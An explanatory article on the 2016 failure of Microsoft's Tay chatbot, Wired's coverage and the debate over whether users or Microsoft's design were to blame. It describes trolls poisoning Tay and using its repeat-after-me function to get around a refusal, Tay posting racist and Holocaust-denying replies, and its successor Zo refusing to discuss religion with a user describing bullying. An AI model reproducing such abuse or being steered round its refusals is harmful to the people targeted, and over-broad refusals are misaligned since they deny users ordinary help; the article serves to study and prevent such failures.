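# Wired's reporting on Microsoft's Tay chatbot failure in 2016

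## Tay's launch and shutdown, and what Wired published

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it began posting racist, antisemitic and sexist messages. The failure drew heavy press coverage. Wired, an American technology magazine, published an article on 25 March headlined "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk". In February 2017, Wired published an opinion piece, "How to Keep Your AI From Turning Into a Racist Monster".

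Commentators immediately disagreed about what had gone wrong, and scholars later took up the debate. Some blamed the users who set out to corrupt Tay. Others blamed Microsoft for how it built and released the chatbot, and still others argued that nobody can fully predict what a system will do once it learns from the public.

### Makers, persona and purpose

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the Bing search engine team, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), published the day after the launch. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a peer-reviewed study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, names Microsoft's Fuse Labs as Bing's partner instead. The name was short for "thinking about you", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study.

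Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a young American woman. Neff and Nagy put her age at 18 to 24, while New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), an essay on machine learning and culture, gives her age as 19. The intended audience was people aged 18 to 24 in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). Tay wrote in slang, with emojis and animated images. Its Twitter profile called it Microsoft's "AI fam" with "zero chill". Two days after Wired's first article, Matt Scherer, a commentator on AI regulation, explained in a post that "fam" meant someone you consider family and having no chill meant being reckless (*Tay the Racist Chatbot*, 2016).

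People could send Tay a selfie and get a comment on it, ask for a horoscope or a joke, or play Two Truths and a Lie. Neff and Nagy quote a press report in which a Microsoft researcher on the project described it as "really designed to be entertainment". The company also called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding".

Microsoft also promised that Tay would learn from its users. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," the company said on its website, as Spokane Public Radio reported, and Tay's Twitter profile had nearly the same line. This meant learning after release, in which material from the public changes a system's behaviour once it is in use. Tay's initial language had come from machine learning, which builds a program's behaviour from examples instead of having people write every rule by hand. The examples were anonymised public data, and comedians wrote further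 material for Tay.

An ordinary conversation with Tay could be rather vague. In Ftrain's *Tay, This Week's It Bot*, the writer describes asking Tay what database it used. Tay replied that talking with humans was its only way to learn. When the writer asked whether the database was SQL Server, a Microsoft product, Tay answered "it is pretty addicting?" The writer thought this was typical of a chatbot.

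### XiaoIce, the Chinese predecessor

Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft already ran in China. By 2016 XiaoIce had 20 million registered users, mainly on the social platforms Sina Weibo and Tencent WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy take these figures from an article by the head of the XiaoIce team, so they are Microsoft's own. People went to XiaoIce for jokes, poems and ghost stories, and some for company after a breakup or losing a job. It could recognise a dog in a photograph and comment on the breed.

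XiaoIce relied partly on retrieval. It stored conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and used them to rank possible replies. Its developers claimed that the stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. They also wrote that the chatbot had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and would only get better.

XiaoIce and Tay were very different from the first chatbots. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum created in the early 1960s, picked out keywords in a message and used fixed rules to rephrase the message, usually as a question, as a psychotherapist might. It could not learn from a conversation. XiaoIce and Tay kept some of the old techniques, such as deflecting a hard question or answering it with indignation, but their developers also gave them opinions and some unpredictability because they assumed that people want more than efficiency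 from a chatbot. A rude or odd reply from Tay was therefore not, by itself, a sign of a fault.

Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who later apologised for Tay, had wondered whether an AI like the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* recounts that Microsoft then re-engineered XiaoIce for the American market. How much the two programs had in common is less certain than most retellings suggest. Ethics Unwrapped says only that Tay was "apparently" based on XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy are firmer about the shared technology, but they call the code "functionally similar" in one sentence and "the same code" in another. If Microsoft changed much of the code, the contrast between how the chatbots fared in China and the United States is much weaker evidence for the influence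 of the setting than if the code was the same.

### From launch to shutdown

Tay's first post, on the morning of 23 March 2016, read "hellooooooo world!!!", with a picture of the globe for the "o" in "world". Early press coverage was mostly amused. Reporters found Tay funny, snarky and at times confusing in the way a teenager can be, and they noticed that it would readily be rude or take sides.

Users then turned the conversation to race and politics, and several goaded Tay. It began to post praise of Hitler, racist abuse and conspiracy theories, including the claim that the Moon landings were a hoax. It also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer and anti-harassment activist whom the online campaign Gamergate had already targeted. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" with a clapping-hands emoji, an example that New America discusses.

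Some of the offensive posts came from Tay's repeat-after-me function, which posted a user's words back on request. People used it to make Tay publish slogans they had written or chosen. The function does not explain every offensive post, since the reply about the Holocaust answered a question.

Microsoft deleted some of the worst posts and then stopped the chatbot. Tay's last message before the shutdown, sent about 16 hours after its first, began "c u soon humans need sleep now" and thanked people for so many conversations. The company locked the account and announced that it was working to make Tay safe. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), a paper on chatbot design, says Microsoft deleted the account. This appears to be a mistake, since Neff and Nagy report that the account had 189,000 followers at the end of April.

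Counts of Tay's posts differ a little:

- Neff and Nagy give about 93,000, as the account stood at the end of April 2016.
- New America gives more than 96,000 for the 16 hours alone.
- Scherer, writing that week, says nearly 100,000 in less than a day.

Microsoft's deletions may explain why the latest count is the lowest, though this explanation does not appear in any of the three works. By any of these counts, Tay posted around 100 messages a minute, far more than a person could have read in real time.

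Lee published Microsoft's apology on 25 March. On 30 March, the company accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The chatbot posted some remarks about smoking cannabis and then fell into a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. These posts filled the feeds of Tay's followers, by then about 200,000 people, because each one mentioned Tay's own account name. Microsoft took Tay offline again and made the account private.

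Microsoft said somebody had inadvertently switched Tay back on during a test. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) instead says that Microsoft launched a renewed version, which soon behaved even worse than the first. However, the posts about cannabis and the loop were a nuisance, and less serious than the earlier praise of Hitler. Microsoft never released Tay again, and in December 2016 it brought out a successor called Zo.

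### Wired's two articles

Davey Alba wrote the article published on 25 March 2016, the same day as Lee's apology. The notes to New America's essay give Alba's name and the date. Apart from the two headlines, this account of Wired's articles relies on what other works report about them.

New America cites Alba's article twice. The first citation supports a sentence about people who responded to the failure by arguing that technology is neutral and that Tay simply held up a mirror to society. If Alba argued this, the article belongs with those that blame users. But the same note cites two other works, and one of them, Neff and Nagy's study, does not take that position. Neff and Nagy found the mirror argument in the tweets they collected, called it not fully satisfying, and pointed to a long-held idea in social studies of technology that design is never neutral. Alba's article could also report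 the view without endorsing it, so the citation is decent evidence that the mirror argument appears in the article but weaker evidence that Alba agreed with it.

The second citation comes in a passage on XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that New America presents as a success in a social setting "where free speech is more restricted". Alba's article therefore seems to have at least mentioned XiaoIce. The note doesn't make clear whether Alba made the comparison about free speech or only supplied the facts about XiaoIce.

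Scherer, the other early source, collected headlines about Tay and named those from CNET and Wired as his favourites. Wired's was probably the headline on Alba's article, which was two days old when he wrote. He complained that the media as a whole had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay and had paid too little attention to the people who designed it. But he added that most of the stories he had listed stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble and could have guarded against it. He did not say which outlets' stories did so, so Alba's article may or may not have been among them.

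Magazine editors often write the headlines, and an article with a headline addressed to the reader can also criticise the company. The phrase "It's Your Fault" is therefore not enough to establish what Alba argued.

Wired may have published more about Tay than these two pieces. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues included it in a sample of 56 news stories for their study of how the media assigned responsibility. They chose Wired as one of three technology outlets, well known in Spain, that had published the most about Tay between April and November 2016. Neither of the two articles falls within those months, so either Wired ran other stories about Tay or the stated period is inexact. The period may well be inexact, because many of the stories in the sample report the shutdown and the apology, both of which happened in March. The study gives results only for the whole sample, so its percentages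 cannot be applied to Wired's coverage in particular.

Less information is available about the second article, WIRED's *How to Keep Your AI from Turning into a Racist Monster* (2017). A user of TagTeam, a link-sharing service at Harvard, bookmarked it on 14 February 2017, and its web address also places it in that month. The bookmark lists no author or summary. The headline indicates that the article gives advice on preventing racist behaviour in AI, but it does not mention Tay or Microsoft, or show whom the writer held responsible for Tay. Without a description from someone who discusses the article, it cannot count as support for any of the competing explanations.

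## The case that users were to blame

The argument for blaming users rests on two facts. Many people who wrote to Tay were deliberately trying to make it say offensive things, and XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese predecessor, had run since 2014 without a comparable failure. If the technology was much the same but the results were so different, users seem the most likely cause.

One version of this argument in 2016 blamed a group of pranksters who attacked Tay, and another blamed people online in general, saying Tay reflected how they talk. The two are hard to reconcile, because if a small group corrupted Tay, its posts reveal little about everybody else. The "your" in Wired's headline sounds closer to the second version, whatever Alba's article argued.

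### Microsoft's statements

Microsoft blamed users more directly within days. In its first statement, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". By 24 March it was blaming a "coordinated effort by some users", as Spokane Public Radio reported. A day later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, called that effort an attack.

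In Microsoft's post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee began by saying he was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and he accepted responsibility for it. Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain what the oversight was. Lee said Tay would return once the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

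These claims are compatible, since people can be at fault for exploiting a weakness and a company for leaving it there. However, Lee accepted responsibility only for failing to prepare for one kind of attack, not for the decision to let the public teach a chatbot on Twitter. He also wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people, which made the challenges "just as much social as they are technical".

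Some coverage of the apology repeated the part about users and drew a lesson from it. BBC's *Tay* reported that Microsoft had made clear that Tay's views came from nurture, not nature. It added that Tay had confirmed what everyone already knew, that people on the internet can be cruel.

Microsoft continued to treat the episode as an attack. In 2020 the company and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published a guide to attacks on machine learning that includes the "Microsoft Tay poisoning" as a case study, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*. Data poisoning means feeding a learning system material meant to corrupt what it learns. The term fits any posts that Tay composed from what hostile users had taught it, but it fits less well where Tay only repeated a user's words on request, because that required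 no learning.

### 4chan, 8chan and the question of coordination

Reporters traced much of the abuse to 4chan and 8chan, two message boards known for pranks and offensive material. Neff and Nagy summarise one article that attributed the effort to 4chan's politics board, and another that described people on both boards sharing screenshots of their private conversations with Tay and explaining how they had used the repeat-after-me function. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that a few hours after the launch, somebody on 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

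The clearest evidence of intent is an exchange in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. A Twitter user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment. The user then got the remark by telling Tay to repeat after them, deliberately working around its refusal. According to BuzzFeed News, many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern. People also sent Tay a picture of Hitler, misusing a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

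It is less certain that these people coordinated. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, published in the magazine Reason, accepted that some of them might have been working together but doubted that they needed to. He quoted a Twitter user who said "it doesn't take coordination" for people to post such things at a chatbot. He argued that outsiders constantly mistake the spontaneous behaviour of a subculture for an organised conspiracy, and found it odd that AI developers, whose work depends on behaviour emerging without central direction, would make the same mistake. Walker published on 24 March, before Lee's post, so he was responding to Microsoft's phrase "coordinated effort".

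The reports support a claim of loose coordination, since they describe a public call to flood Tay with abuse and instructions for doing it. But none describes leaders or a division of work, and BuzzFeed News describes people joining in after seeing what others had made Tay say. The writer at Ftrain left the matter open, attributing the result to "some people, acting together or separately". Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues write that hundreds of users sent Tay racist and misogynistic comments, but they give no source for the number and don't separate members of the message boards from other users.

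Coordination matters little to the users' own guilt. Someone who acts alone in goading a chatbot into praising Hitler intends the result as much as someone who answers a call on 4chan. Coordination matters more to Microsoft's defence, because an organised attack might plausibly surprise a company, whereas individual pranksters are a normal part of Twitter and Microsoft should have expected them. Walker leaned towards this view. He thought the most likely lesson was that Microsoft sometimes does dumb things, and that a company that advertises a chatbot with "zero chill" shouldn't be shocked by the result.

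### How far users can answer for what Tay learned

When Tay repeated a message on request, the user had written or chosen the words and could fairly take the blame. Blame for other posts is harder to assign. IEEE Spectrum describes a user who innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum attributes the reply to language that trolls had taught Tay, which is plausible but hard to check. As New America notes, Microsoft described Tay's original training material only as "public data", so outsiders cannot tell how much Tay had picked up before any troll reached it.

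Scherer saw some reasons to be lenient with the designers of such systems. The rules of politeness depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time, so it would be hard to program all of them in advance. Restricting what a system can learn may also stop it from learning useful things. A warning label asking users not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have deterred people who wanted to corrupt it.

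Scherer thought the case for putting most of the blame on users was weaker, however. A system may take in too much material for anyone to trace where it learned something. If its bad behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions by many people, holding any one of them legally responsible might seem unfair. Some people may also teach a system bad habits without meaning to, or without knowing that it is learning from them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption. His argument concerns legal liability, not whether the deliberate trolls were morally to blame.

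### The comparison with XiaoIce

Lee wrote that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, although Vanian reported that it chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan and "never saw anything like this". Neff and Nagy concluded that organised users and the culture of one platform turned code that had worked well elsewhere into an embarrassment for its makers.

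XiaoIce and Tay differed in more than their users. XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, and Vanian thought that local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried to troll it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a similar argument from Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica. Bright wrote that Chinese users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts, and that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would delete the messages. Neff and Nagy also mention that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which would have given pranksters a smaller audience.

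XiaoIce's record is therefore weak evidence that Twitter's users were the decisive cause. It fits equally well with the view that a chatbot like this needs someone to filter what reaches it, and that censors were already doing so in China. Chinese censorship can't explain the Japanese chatbot's better record, but BuzzFeed News doesn't describe how that chatbot worked or what people said to it.

XiaoIce later ran into trouble too. In August 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took two chatbots offline after they gave politically unwelcome answers, according to a Financial Times story reported in *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017). One was BabyQ, made by Turing Robot. The other was Microsoft's XiaoBing, which *Off-messenger* (The Register, 2017) identifies as XiaoIce. Answers that are awkward for the Chinese government are a very different problem from racist abuse, but XiaoIce could evidently produce answers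 that its hosts would not accept, even in a controlled setting.

### How the press assigned responsibility

Scherer thought the press had neglected the designers. Santa Clara University instead complained that many stories had ignored the deliberate pollution of Tay and had claimed that the chatbot was just reflecting online conversation.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues studied the news frames in 56 stories about Tay from 13 outlets. News frames are the angles by which stories select and stress some facts and so suggest a cause or a culprit. The researchers took general newspapers from a ranking of the most-read news sites in Spain, keeping those with at least two stories devoted to Tay, and added the Guardian, the New York Times and the technology outlets Wired, The Verge and ZDNet. The paper reports six outlets in Spanish and seven in English, but it lists seven in Spanish and six in English.

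Three coders sorted the stories into five frames that earlier researchers had identified in political news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and attribution of responsibility. The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Attribution of responsibility was the main frame, in about half of the stories. Conflict appeared in eight stories, and the economic and moral frames appeared in none. The coders also recorded who was held responsible in each story, the stated cause and who was presented as harmed.

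| What the stories said | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Twitter users were responsible | 40% |
| Microsoft was responsible | 17% |
| The cause was an orchestrated attack by users | About a third |
| The cause was the interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% |
| The cause was a failure of Tay's machine-learning code | 14% |
| Tay was harmed, as if it were a person or a "baby robot" | 33% |
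| Ethnic and religious groups and women were harmed | 12% |
| AI was harmed | 9% |
| Twitter users or people in general were harmed | 9% |
| Microsoft was harmed | 5% |

In a quarter of the stories, the main consequence was that Tay had become a mirror of the worst of humanity, and in a third it was the shutdown and Microsoft's apology. About a fifth repeated remarks by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's annual conference, most often that Microsoft wanted to build technology that "gets the best of humanity and not the worst".

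Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's version of events. Their figures partly support this. Stories named users more than twice as often as they named Microsoft, and far more of them treated the chatbot as a victim than considered the people it had insulted. But fewer than half of the stories named users as the culprit. The researchers also state that most of the news explained the failure as an orchestrated attack, but in their own results only about a third did. Some of those stories may just have been reporting what Lee said. None of the figures is specific to Wired.

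Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues separate responsibility from accountability, by which they mean the obligation to explain and justify what happened. In their view, users must answer for the messages they sent, whether they meant to attack Tay or were only playing. They hold everyone involved, including the users and the designers, responsible for Tay's own posts, but they hold only those who developed Tay and put it on Twitter accountable for them.

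### What Twitter users made of it

For their study of Twitter users, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behaviour or personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and compared their separate impressions to catch anything either had missed.

Some users saw Tay as a naive and vulnerable victim whose behaviour was "our" fault. Some of them blamed millennials, and one asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had only reflected what people find funny. Others saw Tay as a threat. They compared it to the murderous machines of the Terminator films or suspected a wider plot to manipulate the public. They worried about technology escaping human control and paid less attention to the trolls.

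Neff and Nagy give no percentages, so their study can't show which reaction was more common or whether the public blamed users as often as the press did. They also didn't set out to explain why Tay turned offensive. They found neither theme fully satisfying and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people and a program like Tay interact. People act through the program, the program depends on what people give it, and the result belongs wholly to neither. On this account, the trolls were a cause of Tay's posts, but they could only work with what Microsoft had built.

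## The case that Microsoft's design was to blame

Critics argued that Microsoft could have foreseen the harm. Abuse on Twitter was well known, users could get Tay to repeat and learn from what they sent it, and its public posts could hurt people. On this view, Microsoft should have planned for hostile users and was no less to blame because those users were also at fault.

### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the trouble

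In the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming." A day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) also argued that nobody at Microsoft should have been surprised. Its writer had complained on Twitter that Tay couldn't say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a remark about Swift and rape. The writer had done little to provoke this, although other users may already have taught Tay to talk that way.

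These critics spoke after Tay had failed, when it was easy to call the failure obvious. Earlier incidents and studies are better evidence, because Microsoft could have known about them before the launch. Fortune (2016) recalled that people had made an earlier Coca-Cola bot post *Mein Kampf*. Ftrain's *Meet Tay* quotes the journalist Derek Mead, who mentioned the same incident and wrote that almost every major corporate campaign online gets trolled. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study that found people tended to be rude and domineering towards computer agents, and a 2015 study that found they regularly used swear words and sexual words with chatbots.

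XiaoIce's good record may have reassured Microsoft, but its users lived under censorship, so that record was a poor guide to how Tay would fare on Twitter. Two years after Tay's failure, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director, admitted that "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world" (Vanian, 2018, *Unmasking A.I.’s Bias Problem*). His admission supports the critics because it suggests that Microsoft neglected the question rather than studied it and got the answer wrong.

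### Sinders's and Quinn's criticisms

Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots for another technology company, published *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) the day after the launch. She argued that a bot that "can be taught to be racist" has a design flaw, and that its builders are at fault. She explained that a chatbot's training depends on which questions people ask and how often, so many racist questions will make it more racist unless its designers have set limits to counter this.

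Sinders did not think hostile users were unusual. People like to find out where a machine breaks, she wrote, just as they run into walls in video games to look for glitches. This is useful because it shows engineers how a system can fail. She therefore called it a gross oversight to assume that users would be polite, especially on Twitter, which has a history of harassment of women. She wrongly said that Tay talked to people only on Twitter. It was also on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, but the damage happened on Twitter.

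Sinders's standard is very demanding if taken literally. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a Twitter bot that made paintings, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that most bots that reply to people are open to this kind of attack. Most of them would therefore be defective by her standard. Sinders made a more modest point to the Los Angeles Times, that a program which learns from its input "needs constant maintenance". She also hoped that Microsoft would release Tay again after more work. The more modest point is easier to defend, and it is enough for a case against Microsoft.

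New America quotes Zoe Quinn, the game designer whom Tay had insulted, as saying that anyone who does not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" during the design process has failed. By that standard, a bad result doesn't prove that a company failed, because a careful company could ask the question and still miss something.

New America goes further and suggests that designers ask what is at stake for the people involved and whether machine learning suits the task at all. Its essay notes that Tay also took part in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, and argues that such harm matters in its own right, not only because it damages a company's reputation.

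### What Microsoft had done to protect Tay

In his apology, Peter Lee said Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay. Other accounts partly support him. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News Tay had some filters for vulgarity. The technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, reported that Tay gave "safe, canned answers" on certain hot topics. One was Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold. Sinders noticed the prepared answers about Garner but found that Microsoft had not prepared any for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate.

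Developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", according to WGBH, an American public broadcaster that carried the same story about Tay as Spokane Public Radio. Tay apparently lacked this safeguard too. After the shutdown, Horvitz asked his senior language-processing staff to find out what had gone wrong. Vanian reports that they quickly concluded the team had overlooked basic good practice for chatbots. Simpler programs usually had lists of banned words, but nothing limited the kind of material Tay would absorb.

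Boing Boing (2016) went too far in claiming that Microsoft had failed to take even the most basic precautions. But the precautions Microsoft did take make the failure harder to excuse. Its team prepared answers about Garner, so it must have expected people to raise race and police violence with Tay, and it could also have expected questions about Hitler.

Motherboard, another technology outlet, published Sarah Jeong's article "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist" on the same day as Wired's first article. Jeong interviewed people who built Twitter bots, including Parker Higgins, who said it was easy to stop a bot from using slurs: "You just add one more line." Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes him and adds that the team behind XiaoIce had installed measures to screen out objectionable material. If so, Microsoft already had some experience with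 the problem.

Rob Dubbin ran Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that imitated a teenage girl and replied only to people who followed it. Offensive remarks kept getting past its filter, so he had to keep adjusting it, and he deleted some posts by hand. Boing Boing quotes his surprise that anyone would let a bot post "ten thousand times an hour" and expect no regrets. His method could not have worked at the speed Microsoft chose for Tay.

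Tay's human persona was another such design choice. Rosenberg (2016), in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, quotes the botmaker Darius Kazemi, who tried to make his bots seem as alien as possible. Kazemi took responsibility for anything bad they said, but he thought it hurt people less coming from something that did not seem human.

### What a list of banned words catches and misses

The simplest filter compares a message with a list of forbidden words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes one that Kazemi made freely available to other botmakers. It rejects any post that contains an entry on the list. Some entries are only the beginnings of words, to catch variants of a slur, so the filter also blocks harmless words that contain the same letters, such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous". Kazemi said he was willing to lose a few such words to avoid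 letting slurs through.

A list of this kind would have stopped some of Tay's worst posts. If the list had included "Hitler", Tay could not have posted its remark about Ricky Gervais and atheism. But Tay's reply to the question about the Holocaust, "It was made up", contains no offensive word. To stop it, Microsoft would have had to filter the question as well, and Tay would then have refused to discuss the Holocaust with anybody. Users can also disguise words by changing their spelling, as people did in early chat rooms.

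Champandard therefore thought that no finite list would solve the problem. He said a list of permitted replies would be safer but would remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told Popular Science that the problem "goes way beyond having a dictionary of bad words", because Tay didn't understand what it was saying. He was working on teaching AI systems social behaviour from stories, by rewarding them for acting as a story's protagonist would. At the time he had tried this only in simulations, so Microsoft could not have added it to Tay.

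Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, object that banned-word lists also shut down legitimate talk about race. Blocking "Pakistan" stops a chatbot from discussing the country or anyone with roots there. The same word can be an insult from one speaker and a reclaimed term from another. People can also express racism without using slurs, so blocking slurs doesn't remove it.

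They propose training chatbots on collections of varied conversations about race, such as discussions of history or talks between parents and children. They also suggest linking chatbots with different specialities, so that one could bring in another when it could not handle a conversation. Building good collections would take money and labour, but they note that the technology industry has plenty of both.

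Their objection shows that a list is a poor permanent solution, but it does not excuse Microsoft. A crude list could still have been a sensible precaution for the first day of a chatbot meant to entertain, because boring or evasive answers about the Holocaust would have done much less harm than denying it.

### Controls on what a chatbot learns

Microsoft had options besides filtering words. Hammond's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) lists several that people had suggested: stopping Tay from learning from a single user, keeping newly learned material out of its public posts, or having a person moderate what it said. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, suggests that Microsoft could have marked which users or conversations were suitable to learn from. Microsoft could also have limited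 learning to private messages, which would have denied trolls an audience.

Pandorabots, which runs a platform for building chatbots, used a stricter rule. Its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that people on 4chan had organised several times to corrupt Mitsuku, one of its chatbots, and had failed because of these safeguards (*Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*).

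The Mitsuku comparison is stronger evidence against Microsoft than the XiaoIce comparison is against users. Mitsuku apparently faced attackers from the same message board as Tay, but it had a different design and fared much better. However, the evidence comes from a company with an interest in promoting its own product. Human approval would also have been slow, so Microsoft would have lost much of the quick learning from the public that it advertised.

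Hammond thought that the usual fixes missed the root problem, that Tay "had no idea what it was saying". He didn't expect Microsoft to build a chatbot that understood everything, but argued that it would be enough for Tay to recognise and point out attempts to trick it. He also wanted it to name the source of any new "fact" it posted, and guessed that the shame of being named would stop even the nastiest users. This seems doubtful, since people on 4chan and 8chan were already showing off what they had made Tay say.

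### Zo, the successor

Microsoft was more cautious with Zo, which it released in December 2016. Zo would not discuss politics or racism, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that Zo first ran on Kik, away from the public view that had made Tay's failure visible. It later reached other services, including Twitter. Horvitz told Vanian that Microsoft now introduced its chatbots slowly and closely monitored their behavior as more people used them.

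Zo still made mistakes. In 2017 it called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, who had asked about healthcare. It also offered an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter sent only bin Laden's name. Microsoft said such answers were rare and it had taken action to prevent them. Zo also called Windows "spyware".

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo. An offensive answer therefore didn't require an attack, which counts against blaming users alone for such failures. But Zo's reported lapses were much milder than Tay's. Its filters, private setting and closer monitoring may all have helped, though it's impossible to tell from its record which mattered most.

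The filters caused problems of their own. In 2018 a Quartz writer described more than a year of conversations with Zo. When the writer told it "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the writer said the bullying was for being Muslim, Zo refused to discuss religion or politics. It reacted badly to a mention of a bar mitzvah, but chatted normally about going to church. If the user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation.

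Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation and was still refining its limits. Shortly after Quartz contacted the company, Zo began responding to the words "Jews" and "Arabs" by first trying to change the subject, although it still eventually left the conversation.

Filtering also did not prevent subtler offence. In September 2017, Schlesinger and colleagues told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they later asked what it thought, in a message with a typo, Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeast of North America. The researchers considered this disrespectful because Zo seemed to treat one Indigenous nation as interchangeable with another. No sensible blocklist would include the word, since only the context made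 it offensive.

### Responsibility and accountability

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues make the case against Microsoft more precisely. They distinguish responsibility from accountability, drawing on two approaches to the acts of chatbots. One spreads responsibility across everyone and everything a chatbot interacts with, because a system that learns from its surroundings has no single author. The other focuses on the people and institutions that design and manage the chatbot.

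Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that everyone involved shares responsibility, but that only Tay's makers should be held accountable. In their view, Tay could not tell right from wrong, but its designers should have known the design could cause harm and should have built in some values from the start.

Accountability in their sense can also be backward-looking, assigning blame or punishment after something goes wrong, or forward-looking, setting out duties that might prevent the next failure. Lee's apology was mainly backward-looking. They criticise the press for treating the apology and shutdown as the end of the matter, without asking what companies should have to do before they release a chatbot.

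Their division of blame is less convincing where Tay repeated a user's words exactly. A user who told Tay to repeat a slogan was using it to publish that slogan, so it seems odd to blame the user only for the request. Microsoft would still have to explain why it offered the function.

Microsoft explained little about how Tay worked. When BuzzFeed News asked, the company called the technology "part of the special sauce". Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studied automated news systems at the University of Maryland, told Popular Science that more openness about Tay's training data and methods might have softened the reaction, because people could have investigated the causes of apparent racial bias themselves.

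### Scherer's argument for a legal duty

Scherer considered what the law might demand of developers. He did not think Tay raised much of a legal problem, and he doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue for defamation over its posts. He worried more about systems with serious uses, such as education or weapons, that might learn harmful behaviour from the people around them.

He had some sympathy for designers but expected the law to give them a duty to guard their systems against corruption. If the law were lenient with designers, liability would have to fall on the people who taught the system, who are often hard to trace or barely to blame. Someone harmed by the system might then have nobody to hold liable.

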